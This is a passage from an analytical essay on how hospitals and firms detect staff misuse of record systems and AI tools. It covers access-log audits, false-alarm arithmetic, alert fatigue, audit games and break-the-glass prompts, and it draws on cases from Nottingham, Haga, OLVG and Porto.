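| California Pacific Medical Center | 12 months | 858 | 72 |
| Berkeley Medical Center | 10 months | 7,400 | 740 |
| Covenant HealthCare | 9 months | 6,197 | 689 |

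The employees who opened records at the highest rate tended to be found soonest. This is partly because the rate is the total divided by the duration, but the two shortest cases also affected by far the most patients in total. Very heavy use may stand out, or more victims may mean more chances of a complaint. We can't tell which, because there are only seven cases and Perez doesn't say how the hospitals discovered theirs.

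These durations probably understate how long snooping lasts, because they include only cases that somebody found. An employee who opens one neighbour's record every few months may never appear in such a table.

Auditing succeeded in the California case. In October 2014 California Pacific Medical Center, a 785-bed hospital in San Francisco, audited its record system and found that a pharmacist had improperly opened the records of 14 patients. The hospital then widened its investigation and found 844 more affected patients, going back to October 2013. McCann credits the audit with the initial discovery and mentions no complaint.

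The first audit identified fewer than 2% of the affected patients, but it gave the hospital the pharmacist's name, so the hospital could check every other record the pharmacist had opened. This is the strongest argument for keeping a complete log even if nobody can read most of it, because one confirmed act can lead the hospital to a year of others. Someone still has to find the first act, which took a year in this case.

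### Why reported cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of incidents found divided by the number that happened. Reports to a regulator help estimate only the first number. The ICO's 300 reports would imply about 600 incidents if British health organisations found and reported half of them, but 30,000 if they found and reported 1%.

A rise in reports could mean that snooping has increased, that hospitals have bought monitoring software, or that publicity about Nottingham has led more patients to ask questions. A hospital that has never reported a case may have honest staff, or it may never have looked for snooping.

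Public cases also probably exaggerate how often snooping is discovered through complaints. When a case begins with a complaint, someone outside the hospital already knows about it and may talk to the press. The BBC's *More than 90 NHS staff viewed attacks victims' data* drew on details from a relative of a Nottingham victim. When a hospital finds snooping itself, it can deal with it quietly, as the Southport trust apparently did. We therefore can't use public cases to work out what share of discoveries begin with a complaint.

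The Nottingham investigation comes closest to providing a real detection rate, because the trust checked everybody who had opened three particular patients' records. At least 25 people had snooped, and the trust had detected none of them before the solicitor's letter. It missed them all because nobody had run the search, so these were not independent failures. The Southport trust did run such a search and would presumably have scored well on the same measure.

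A hospital could estimate the share of snooping it finds by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accesses, using the result to estimate the total amount of snooping, and comparing that total with the number of cases it found in the ordinary way. Denmark's random audits are an example of the first step. Investigating a large enough sample takes a lot of work. If 1 access in 10,000 is improper, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one case, and somebody has to work out the reason for each of the other accesses. In Nottingham, managers generally filled in a six-page form for each person whose access was not obviously legitimate.

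### Showing patients their own log

If complaints are effective at exposing snooping, hospitals could make them easier by showing patients who has opened their records. medConfidential wants the NHS to do this in its app. It argues that patients are well placed to notice an access that makes no sense, because only they are present at all of their appointments. It also expects staff to snoop less if they know patients will see their names.

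Patients also know about their own relationships, which is probably their biggest advantage in spotting snooping. medConfidential mentions a stalker who worked at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge and read the victim's GP notes, and single doctors who look up women they are dating. In the hospital's log, these lookups look like a clinician opening a record, but the patient would recognise the name at once.

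According to medConfidential, the Department of Health considered informing patients in 2024 but decided that it would be too complex technically and legally. The group replies that the technology can already do it, which may be true but does not address the legal objection.

A practical objection is that patients would see many unfamiliar names, most of them belonging to staff who had done nothing wrong. The trust initially found that 50 people had legitimate reasons to open the records of the three people who died in Nottingham, even though all three were dead on arrival or died soon afterwards. A patient who spent a month in hospital might see a far longer list. Some patients would ask why pharmacists, laboratory staff and clerks they had never met had opened their records, and staff would have to spend time answering each question.

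*Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses* (Duffy, 2013) describes software that adds a description to each entry in an access log and colours the entry according to how suspicious it looks. The US health department had proposed a rule that would let patients obtain a report of every access to their records, and Duffy expected that so much information might confuse patients and dismay administrators. Duffy tried the software on several months of log data from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. The data did not identify patients, so the trial could not show whether real patients would spot snooping.

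Staff have privacy rights too. The Nottingham trust refused to give the bereaved families the confidential annexes that named the staff it had cleared, and offered a table of the reasons instead. An NHS app could show job titles rather than names, but if a woman's former partner opened her record, she would see only "nurse" and might not know who it was.

Many of the patients in the prominent British cases were dead. A log in a patient's app would have helped in the cases of Oliver McGowan and Noah Woods only if their parents could see it.

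Letting patients see who has opened their records seems most useful where hospital audits are weakest. A hospital can easily predict that staff will look up the victims of a notorious attack and can check for this itself, but it has no list of its employees' former partners to check. Estonia already gives patients this access, but medConfidential provides no figures, for Estonia or anywhere else, on how much snooping patients discover this way.

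### Misuse without a complainant

The Nottingham families could start an investigation because they knew that hospital staff had access to the records, and because the attacks were so widely known that snooping was easy to suspect. Much AI misuse has no victim who knows enough to suspect it.

If an employee pastes a client's contract into a public chatbot, the client will usually never know. When the KPMG partner used AI to answer an exam question, no particular person was harmed who could complain. A colleague whose photograph somebody has manipulated may find out, but only if the image circulates. If someone at an AI company uses an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack, there is no victim until the attack happens, and even then the victim will have little reason to connect the attack with that company's usage log.

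Without a complaint, detection depends on all four steps in the chain. Colleagues can still report what they see, as they do in hospitals, but there is little for them to notice when an employee is working at a keyboard.

Even if a client becomes suspicious, the log may be hard to search on the client's behalf. A hospital log has a field for the patient, so one query lists everyone who opened that person's record, but AI usage logs are mostly organised by user. Suppose a client asks its law firm whether anyone has put its documents into an AI tool. If the firm uses Copilot, it can search the event records for the client's files that Copilot opened. To find pasted text, it has to search the stored prompts for distinctive phrases, if it kept them. If the lawyer used a personal account on a phone, neither search will find anything, and the firm may tell the client in good faith that there is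 no sign of a problem.

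## Alert volume, false alarms and the limits of human review

An organisation that receives no complaint has to find misuse among its alerts, and it usually has far more alerts than its staff can examine.

### The size of the queue

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee logs about 1.8 million accesses per workday, according to Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Get Your Workload in Order*. At that rate, it passes the University of Michigan's weekly total of 4 million log entries within three workdays. Vanderbilt's rules trigger alerts for more than 30,000 of those daily accesses, or roughly one in 60.

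If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, 30,000 alerts a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the teams that watch company networks for attacks, defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. For a team that gets through 50 of those alerts a day, slightly more than one person could manage at that pace, the rate would be 99.83%.

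Ten minutes per alert is only an assumption. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that compares personnel data with activity in patient records and flags staff who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or VIPs. The privacy office must then determine whether each access was improper, sometimes with help from the employee's supervisor or the human resources department. Health Catalyst, a healthcare data company, claims that a new monitoring platform at Johns Hopkins, the Baltimore hospital group, cut the time per investigation from 75 minutes to five. Even at five minutes each, investigating Vanderbilt's alerts would keep more than 300 people busy.

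Removing duplicates would probably help more. Over 28 workdays in 2017, 79.5% of the accesses at Vanderbilt were repeats, in which an employee reopened the same patient's record on the same day. If alerts repeat as often as accesses do, and reviewers can settle all the repeats of an alert with one decision, the 30,000 alerts would shrink to about 6,150, which would still take 128 people to review.

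Company networks produce similar queues. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) shows a week of alerts from one of several detection tools at a company. Six rules produced 15,060 alerts that week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 360 hours of work a day.

### What privacy offices examine

Few hospitals publish how many alerts or log entries their staff examine, and the available figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

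Johns Hopkins is an exception because its privacy office investigates the cases it receives, so its review rate for alerts is close to 100%. Its monitoring software, Protenus, analyses more than 30 million accesses a day and sends the office 20 to 40 cases a month, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018). That is only about one case for every 30 million accesses, so the software screens out nearly all accesses without human review.

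Johns Hopkins reviews a high share of its alerts, but it may have achieved this by flagging less of the misuse. Any organisation can reach a review rate of 100% by raising the alert threshold until its staff can keep up. We can therefore learn little from a review rate unless we also know how much misuse never raises an alert, and Johns Hopkins doesn't give that figure.

The office had identified 237 violations in about two and a half years. At 20 to 40 cases a month, it would have investigated 600 to 1,200 cases, so roughly 20% to 40% were violations. That is very good precision for this kind of work, but it is hard to reconcile with Health Catalyst's claim that only 3% of notifications on the new platform were false positives, down from 83% before. Perhaps the 3% comes from a shorter period or a looser definition of a breach. I trust the hospital's own counts more, because readers can at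 least check them against each other.

It is also unclear whether 237 violations is a lot. That is about eight a month in a system with almost 6 million patient records, whereas the monitoring system in the email trial by Jiang and colleagues flagged about 63 employees a month at a single academic medical centre. A difference this large could easily come from how the two systems decide what to flag, although staff at one hospital may also behave much worse than staff at another.

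The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has documented two hospitals that examined far less. Haga hospital in The Hague randomly checked six patient records a year, according to Security Magazine. SmartHealth's *AP privacy rapport wat ging er echt mis bij het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019) reports that the hospital had 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits in 2017, which works out to about one record checked for every 26,000 first visits. The regulator investigated after the hospital reported improper access to a celebrity's record. The hospital was fined €460,000, and 85 staff received official warnings over that one record (DutchNews.nl, 2019).

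Haga argued that checking the logs takes a lot of work and that it could manage only spot checks. The regulator did not accept this, because it wanted systematic checks directed at risk and Haga was checking six random records a year.

The second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, treats about 500,000 patients a year and had 5,890 employees in 2018, according to the regulator's decision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Boetebesluit OLVG*, 2021). Between 1 January 2018 and 17 April 2019, it made two random checks of a patient's access log and eight "incidental" ones (Privacy Matters, *The Netherlands*). The regulator fined it €440,000. Both hospitals came to the regulator's attention because staff had snooped, so they may be worse than average.

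Evidence about the typical hospital is weak. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, states that the average hospital generates 60 million auditable events a month and audits 1,000 of them by hand, or one in 60,000, but it gives no source. SAI360's *2024 HIPAA Benchmark Report* (2024), a survey by a compliance software company, found that just over 37% of respondents had more than one full-time privacy employee. Most of the others presumably had one or none. SAI360's *2025 HIPAA Benchmark Report* (2025) found that more respondents were monitoring staff access than before, but that organisations still learned of privacy incidents mainly from employees' reports.

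### Why nearly all alerts are false alarms

Suppose that staff at a firm send 200,000 prompts a day to an AI assistant and that 10 of these are misuse, a base rate of 1 in 20,000. The firm's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day:

- true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts = 199,990 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000
- precision = 9 / (9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.45%

A reviewer would have to read more than 220 alerts to find one case of misuse. The numbers are invented, but a detector with these error rates would look excellent in most tests.

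We can also work backwards from the precision that the firm wants. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and p the desired precision, the highest false-alarm rate the firm can tolerate is

a = b × s × (1 − p) / ((1 − b) × p)

For true and false alerts to be equal in number (p = 0.5), the share of proper prompts wrongly flagged (a) would have to fall to 0.0045%, less than 1/200 of the original rate.

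| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.45% | 335 hours |
| 0.1% | 200 | 4.3% | 35 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 | 31% | 5 hours |
| 0.0045% | 9 | 50% | 3 hours |

Better sensitivity hardly changes this. If the detector caught all ten cases instead of nine, precision would rise from 0.45% to 0.5%.

Reviewers can find more misuse with a detector that misses more of it, if it also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the firm can review 50 alerts a day. With the original detector, 50 alerts picked at random from the queue contain 0.22 cases of misuse on average, or about one case every four or five days. Now suppose the firm makes the detector stricter, so that it catches only half of all misuse but has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. It produces 25 alerts a day, the reviewers read them all, and five are misuse. The reviewers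 now see 22 times as many real cases, although sensitivity has fallen by almost half.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and because misuse is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. If the firm managed to review all 2,000 of a day's false alerts and its reviewers wrongly judged 1% of them to be misuse, they would accuse 20 innocent employees that day, compared with at most nine guilty ones.

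Published error rates need careful comparison because people use "false-positive rate", or "false-alarm rate", for two different measures. In the calculation above, it is the share of proper events that raise an alert. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on experiments with security analysts, reports false-alarm rates above 95% for network intrusion detection systems, but there the rate is the share of alerts that are false. A system in which 95% of alerts are false has a precision of 5%, about eleven times that of the invented firm's detector, which has a false-alarm rate of 1% under the first definition.

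Some of the false alarms come from how the rules are designed. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied intrusion-detection rules at a security operations centre, a team that reviews security alerts for an organisation. Rules created significantly more unnecessary work if they looked for a proxy for the bad behaviour, or if they lacked throttling, which stops repeated alerts about the same thing. Broad rules, written to catch more, also added work. The centre reduced its workload without losing coverage by designing better rules. Hospital rules rely heavily on proxies. For example, they treat a shared surname as a sign of a family relationship, so strangers who share a common surname will set off alerts.

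### Alert fatigue

Axelsson predicted that security officers would learn to ignore alarms, an effect now called alert fatigue. In the detection chain, it lowers j, the chance that a reviewer recognises misuse. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and nurses, whose software warns them about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests.

Clinicians override most drug-safety alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

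These figures don't show that clinicians are tired of alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because the case is a known exception, or because overriding it is a sound clinical decision. A reviewer who closes 99% of alerts as harmless may likewise be judging them correctly. To show fatigue, a study has to find that people respond worse to alerts when they receive more of them.

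Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied alert fatigue and considered two explanations for it. The first, which they call cognitive overload, is that people receive too much information and lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The second, desensitisation, is that an alert works well when it is new but loses its effect as people get used to it. Overload calls for fewer useless alerts, whereas desensitisation calls for replacing or redesigning the old ones.

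From January 2010 to June 2013, software used by 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York issued about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a 10% drop.

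A clinician's number of patients or visits made no measurable difference to how often they accepted reminders. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders also did not decline over time. Both results fit overload better than desensitisation. But an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

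The New York study is observational, and clinicians who get many reminders tend to have sicker patients, for whom a routine reminder may be less appropriate. The analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses, but probably not perfectly. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

More recent reviews add some support. UK hospital nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, which describes the study, cautions that it relied partly on nurses' self-reports. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which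 were later judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them.

All of these clinicians were interrupted by alerts while trying to treat a patient. Reviewing alerts is a privacy reviewer's job, so the results may not carry over well. Experiments with security tasks are closer to the reviewer's situation. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, in which participants trained on simulated security alarms and then judged a new set. In training, 52% of the alarms were real for one group and 12% for the other. In the test, 32% were real for both groups. The group that had trained with fewer real threats missed more of them in the test and also raised more false alarms. The paper also describes an experiment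 in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer.

In Dutt's test, both groups judged a set with the same share of real alarms, so the difference presumably came from what they had learned to expect. A reviewer at the invented firm would learn from a queue in which fewer than one alert in 200 is real, far below 12%. I know of no experiment with a rate close to that, and extrapolating would be risky.

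An organisation could directly estimate what share of the misuse cases in the queue its reviewers catch by adding invented cases and counting how many they identify. Hardly any organisation seems to have such an estimate. The invented cases would also raise the share of alerts that deserve attention, which might help reviewers stay vigilant.

### Random checks and ranked queues

Suppose the firm keeps its original detector and can review 50 items a day. If it picks them at random from all 200,000 prompts, it will find one case of misuse every 400 working days on average. If it picks them at random from the alerts instead, it will find one every four or five days, as calculated above, which is about 90 times as often.

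Random checks of the whole log can reveal misuse the detector never flags. But in a year of 250 working days, the firm would check only 12,500 prompts and expect to find 0.6 cases. In just over half of such years it would find none, and a manager could easily conclude that there had been no misuse, although staff had misused the system 2,500 times.

Reviewers can do better than picking alerts at random by starting with the most suspicious. Uetz and colleagues tested this for cyberattacks. They gave each alert a risk score and assumed that analysts work down the list until they run out of time. The scores rested on five ideas about how attacks differ from normal activity:

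- The rule that raised the alert has a high severity level.
- Many alerts concern the same computer or user within a short time.
- Several different rules raise alerts about the same computer or user.
- Alerts of this type are rare.
- The alerts do not recur at regular intervals, as those from automated maintenance do.

The rankings were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. An unordered list scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across eight sets of alerts, ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average, and a weighted combination of all five ideas scored 0.92.

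A score of 0.92 still leaves 8% of the false alerts ranked above the average true one. In a queue of 30,000, the average true alert would sit behind about 2,400 false ones, compared with 8,400 if alerts were ranked by severity alone and 15,000 if they were not ranked. Even with the better ranking, a team that reads 50 alerts a day would not reach the average true alert. The average can be misleading, because a good ranking may put many true alerts at the very top and a few near the bottom. The share of the first 50 alerts that are actual misuse would be a more useful figure for a small privacy office.

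This ranking may also not work for employees. An intruder who scans a network, installs software and copies files may trigger many alerts of several types within an hour, but a nurse who opens a former partner's record triggers one alert, if any. Rarity might still help, but the two ideas that depend on clusters of alerts would rank the nurse's alert low. Methods designed to detect snooping use other information, such as whether the patient had an appointment.

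### The audit game

Another weakness of ranking is that employees may work out which alerts nobody reads. *Audit Games* (2013) treats auditing as a game between a defender, such as a hospital, and an employee who might misuse its records. The defender commits to a policy first, then the employee learns it and picks the best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

Yan and colleagues modelled the choice among types of alert as a game between an auditor and a group of employees, each of whom can snoop on one patient or on nobody. The auditor has a fixed budget for reviewing alerts, and chooses the order in which to review the types and a cap on how much of the budget each type can use. The auditor can also draw the order at random each time. The employees know the policy and the chance of each order, but not which order the auditor will draw.

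If p is the chance that the auditor reviews the alert an employee would trigger, the employee can expect

payoff = (1 − p) × gain − p × penalty − cost

where the cost is the effort of snooping. The employee snoops if this is above zero. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the employees gain, the auditor loses. It also assumes that a reviewer always recognises misuse, so j is 1.

An invented example shows why reviewing alerts in a fixed order fails. Each day a hospital gets 100 alerts about staff who open a co-worker's record and 100 about staff who open a neighbour's, and it can review 50 of the 200. An employee gains 12 points from snooping on a co-worker and 10 from snooping on a neighbour. The penalty is 40 points, and snooping takes no effort.

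The hospital always reviews alerts about snooping on co-workers first, because that seems worse. An employee who snoops on a co-worker then has a 50% chance of detection and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 40 = −14, so nobody does it. But the hospital never gets to the alerts about neighbours, so snooping on a neighbour carries no risk and has an expected payoff of 10.

If the hospital instead reviews 25 alerts of each type, picked at random, the chance of detection is 25% for both. Snooping on a co-worker now has an expected value of 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 40 = −1 for the snooper, and snooping on a neighbour has an expected value of −2.5, so the same 50 reviews deter both. The fixed order used far more reviews on co-worker alerts than deterrence required.

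Real cases have more alert types, and the number of alerts is uncertain. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases efficiently, so Yan and colleagues use search shortcuts. They tested these on a small invented problem that they could also solve exactly, and with suitable settings the shortcuts came within about 1% of the best result. The problem had four alert types, an average of 19 alerts a day and a budget of 10 reviews. The best policy capped each type at three reviews and picked the order of types at random from four options, with probabilities of 39%, 8%, 41% and 12%.

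They also tested the method on the Vanderbilt logs from 2017, looking for four links between an employee and a patient: the same last name, the same department, the same address, and homes within half a mile of each other. Combinations of these links defined seven alert types, which produced about 420 alerts on an average day. The last column below gives the share of alerts that the auditor has to review to make snooping no longer worthwhile, calculated from the payoff formula with the paper's penalty of 15 and cost of 1.

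| Link between employee and patient | Alerts a day | Gain from snooping | Share to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last name | 183 | 10 | 36% |
| Department | 32 | 12 | 41% |
| Neighbours | 114 | 12 | 41% |
| Last name and address | 15 | 24 | 59% |
| Last name and neighbours | 24 | 25 | 60% |
| Address and neighbours | 20 | 25 | 60% |
| Last name, address and neighbours | 32 | 27 | 62% |

When reviewers could check at least 90 alerts a day, with 90 being a little over a fifth of the total, the method deterred every employee in the test. It beat all three simpler policies at nearly every daily review limit. The policy that always started with the most harmful type did very poorly, for the same reason as in the invented hospital.

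The figure of 90 deserves some caution, because reviewing every type at the shares in the table would take about 180 reviews on an average day. The test used a sample of 50 employees and 50 patients, so perhaps few of the employees could trigger the more demanding types. Large swings in the daily number of alerts would also change the result somewhat. The paper acknowledges that its gains and penalties are ad hoc, with an unknown effect on the result.

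The test was also much easier than the hospital's actual problem, with about 420 alerts a day rather than 30,000. Under the formula, at a review rate of 0.17%, deterring an employee who gains 10 points from snooping would take a penalty of about 5,400 points, or 540 times the gain. Losing a career might well be that bad, but the prospect would deter only an employee who weighs the risk in this way.

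### Do staff know the audit policy?

The game assumes that employees know the auditor's policy and act rationally on it. *Audit Games* justifies the first assumption on the grounds that employees might learn the policy by watching what happens, or the hospital might publish it. A policy that works even when everybody knows it is also safer than one that depends on secrecy.

Hospital staff seem unlikely to know which alerts the privacy office reviews first, since many of them apparently haven't read even the basic rules. In Avant's *Interview with SA Health CMIO*, a senior doctor in South Australia's public health system says that clinicians have to confirm they are opening records for the right reasons when they first enter the system, and that most click past the notice without reading it.

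The email trial by Jiang and colleagues gives a better test. Notifying staff by email that their access had been detected prevented nearly all repeat snooping. The email would have given them little new information if they had already known how closely they were monitored, so they evidently had not known, or had not been thinking about it. This doesn't prove that they were irrational. A warned employee could reasonably conclude that the privacy office would now be watching them in particular, and stop for that reason.

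Snooping on famous patients is harder to interpret. Any hospital that audits access is likely to check a celebrity's record, so 85 employees at Haga seem to have chosen one of the riskiest records to open. But Haga checked only six records a year, and an employee who knew that would have thought the risk very small. The staff may or may not have known the audit policy.

Each time an employee opens a neighbour's record and nothing happens, they gain a little more evidence that nobody reviews that type of access. The Beacon Health employee who snooped for three years had plenty of this evidence by the end. Employees can therefore learn a fixed order of review even if nobody publishes it.

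Unpredictable checks find less misuse than checks on the highest-ranked alerts if staff don't change their behaviour in response. Suppose that in the invented hospital 2% of alerts about co-workers and 1% of alerts about neighbours are misuse, and that nobody knows the policy. Reviewing 50 co-worker alerts a day finds one case on average. Splitting the 50 reviews equally between the two groups finds 0.75, a quarter fewer. It would make more sense to use most of the reviews on the highest-ranked alerts and a smaller share on a random selection from the rest. The size of that share depends on how many misusers plan around the checks, which nobody has measured in a hospital.

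*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) extends the game by letting the system warn some users, before they open a record, that it may audit the access. These users see the policy while deciding whether to proceed, so the model no longer depends on staff having studied it beforehand.

The assumption that employees know how monitoring works is more realistic for some AI users. An engineer who maintains a company's prompt monitoring can read the flagging rules and see how many alerts are waiting for review. If reviewers always worked through alerts in the same order, that engineer could work out which kinds of misuse nobody checks.

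## Break-the-glass prompts and stated reasons

An access log rarely includes the user's reason for opening a record, so reviewers have to work it out afterwards. A break-the-glass control restricts certain records but lets staff override the restriction if they first click past a warning and say why they need the record. The name refers to breaking the glass to set off a fire alarm, as Stark, Gewald and colleagues explain in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (2018).

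Health care grants access in cases of doubt, while most safety-critical systems refuse it, as Hystad (2014) notes in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access control.

### From the warning to the review

In May 2009 Hospital S. João in Porto introduced a break-the-glass control to comply with a Portuguese law on genetic information. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, describe how it works:

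1. The system marks each report that contains genetic information as it arrives. Eleven doctors can open these reports freely.
2. Any other user who tries to open one sees a warning that they are not authorised, and that going ahead has consequences.
3. The user can turn back, or can continue by choosing a reason from a list or typing one.
4. The system records the time, the session, the report, the user's decision and any reason, even if the user turns back.
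5. Every week the system emails a summary to the users' superiors, who can ask for a fuller justification or take disciplinary action.

Systems differ in which records they restrict. In 2018 Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced a policy for "persons of interest", such as celebrities and public figures. Anyone who tries to open one of their records gets a pop-up warning and must justify the access, according to *To Warn or Not to Warn*. In Kentucky's network for sharing patient records, each healthcare organisation uploads a list of its patients, and its staff see a prompt when they look up anyone else. The Kentucky Health Information Exchange's *‘Break the Glass’ Access Restriction in ePartnerViewer* (2021) explains that the prompt appears once per patient in each login session, and that a reviewer gets an email on any day when somebody overrides it.

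In the Australian state of Victoria, by contrast, clinicians have to break the glass every time they open a sensitive record, even for the same patient, according to Clinicians Health Channel's *Understanding Break Glass protection*. According to Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, its system reports each override to the organisation's privacy officer. It also emails registered patients so that they can complain about an access they can't explain.

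Break-the-glass prompts are meant to make users reconsider while the hospital can still prevent snooping, and to give reviewers a short list of events with reasons attached. They could raise three of the four factors in the detection chain, because the system flags every override, reviewers have time to read a short list, and an informative reason makes misuse easier to recognise.

### How many people turn back

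In its first 15 weeks, the Porto system recorded 385 attempts by users outside the authorised group. The users turned back in 177 cases (46%) and went ahead in 208 (54%).

Counting the 177 as prevented snooping would be a mistake. The attempts came from 130 people, of whom 98 turned back at least once and 83 went ahead at least once, so at least 51 did both. Some who turned back may have clicked on the wrong report or managed without it. Farinha and colleagues suspect that some users mistook the warning for a software error and tried several times in a row.

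They report that access by unauthorised users, as a percentage of the number of genetic reports, fell from 17% in 2008 to 11% in the same period of 2009. But the 2009 figure seems to include attempts that users abandoned. By my calculation, unauthorised users opened genetic reports about 186 times in 2008 and 208 times in 2009, while the number of reports tripled. If doctors mostly open recent reports, the percentage would have fallen somewhat even without a warning.

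At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who received a warning did not go on to open the record. Nearly all alerts there are false alarms, so most of these users probably had a legitimate reason to open it. We don't know whether any patients received worse care as a result.

### When exceptions become routine

The best-known evidence against break-the-glass is *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006), which examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose record system made extensive use of exceptions. Staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that they were almost routine. The researchers concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a standard list.

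A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives approximate figures from a Norwegian study, apparently this one. About 45% of users had used the exception, and they had opened about half of 100,000 patient records with it.

The Norwegian guidance document *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires organisations to document the justification each time staff grant themselves access, and to follow up every case as a nonconformity. But Magnussen and Stavik simulated this work for their master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, and found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all such entries, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job.

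Eight years after Rostad and Edsberg's study, Hystad surveyed users and administrators of a Norwegian record system and found that staff still relied heavily on exceptions and nobody systematically followed up the resulting logs. The ordinary access rules did not match how hospitals treat patients, so staff needed the exceptions to keep patients safe. One suggested improvement was to make exceptions easier to use, which would save clinicians time but probably make each exception even less informative.

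The more often staff use the override for proper accesses, the less it helps reviewers find snooping. Suppose, for illustration, that staff open 100,000 records a day, that 10 of these accesses are snooping, and that all 10 require an override. If staff also use the override for 0.1% of proper accesses, reviewers get a list of about 110 events, of which 9% are snooping. If staff use it for half of all proper accesses, the list has about 50,000 events, of which 0.02% are snooping, only twice the 0.01% share in the whole log.

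Users who see the warning all day also have less reason to read it. The prompt then fails at both of its purposes, even though the hospital still requires a reason for every exception.

A hospital can at least use frequent overrides to find out which of its access rules are wrong. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons they found to work out what staff needed from ordinary access. If 500 overrides a week come from physiotherapists who cover a second ward, the hospital can give them access to that ward and remove those events from the list of overrides. A hospital can also sort the exceptions by plausibility. Stark and colleagues did this with more than 60,000 transactions at a university hospital, whose data protection officer could then examine the questionable ones instead of a random sample.

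### Rare exceptions that nobody checks

A short list doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews it. Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict their records with a code, and healthcare providers can override the restriction in an emergency. Providers used the override 205 times in March 2019, about 0.1% of accesses, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

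Only 8.2% of overrides involved a record that the patient had restricted. The other records had no restrictions to override, so many staff presumably misunderstood the function. The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of every use. Some providers never answered, and some answers pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

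The regulator's *My Health Record Emergency Access* (OAIC, 2024) describes a survey of 150 GP clinics and 150 pharmacies, all of which had used the override in 2022 according to the central log. Of the 222 that answered a question about how often they had used it, 145 (65%) said never, and only 37 gave the right number. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Some kept their own records of override use, though all but one of these records appeared incomplete.

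Providers nationwide used the override 6,557 times in 2022, or about 18 times a day, so one or two people could have read every entry. The main obstacle was that most of the organisations best placed to judge an access didn't know it had happened, whereas in Norway the main obstacle was volume.

### The quality of the reasons

In Porto, users typed their own reason for 32% of overrides. Others chose a standard reason from a list, most often that they needed the information urgently. Farinha and colleagues considered that reason too vague. Another option was "I should belong to the group" that can open genetic reports. This is a complaint about the access rules and doesn't explain why the user needs this patient's report.

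Typed reasons can be even less useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden drug warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed a reason in 13,461 cases, but 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC", which the system accepted. Staff may take more care with privacy prompts if they expect a privacy officer to read the answer.

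A useful reason contains something a reviewer can check. "Patient care" fits almost any access, whereas "covering Dr Silva's clinic this afternoon" can be compared with the rota. A list of standard reasons is quicker for honest staff, but it also gives snoopers a ready-made excuse. A reasonable compromise might be to have staff choose from a short list and add one specific detail, such as the name of the colleague who asked for help.

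### Which patients to protect

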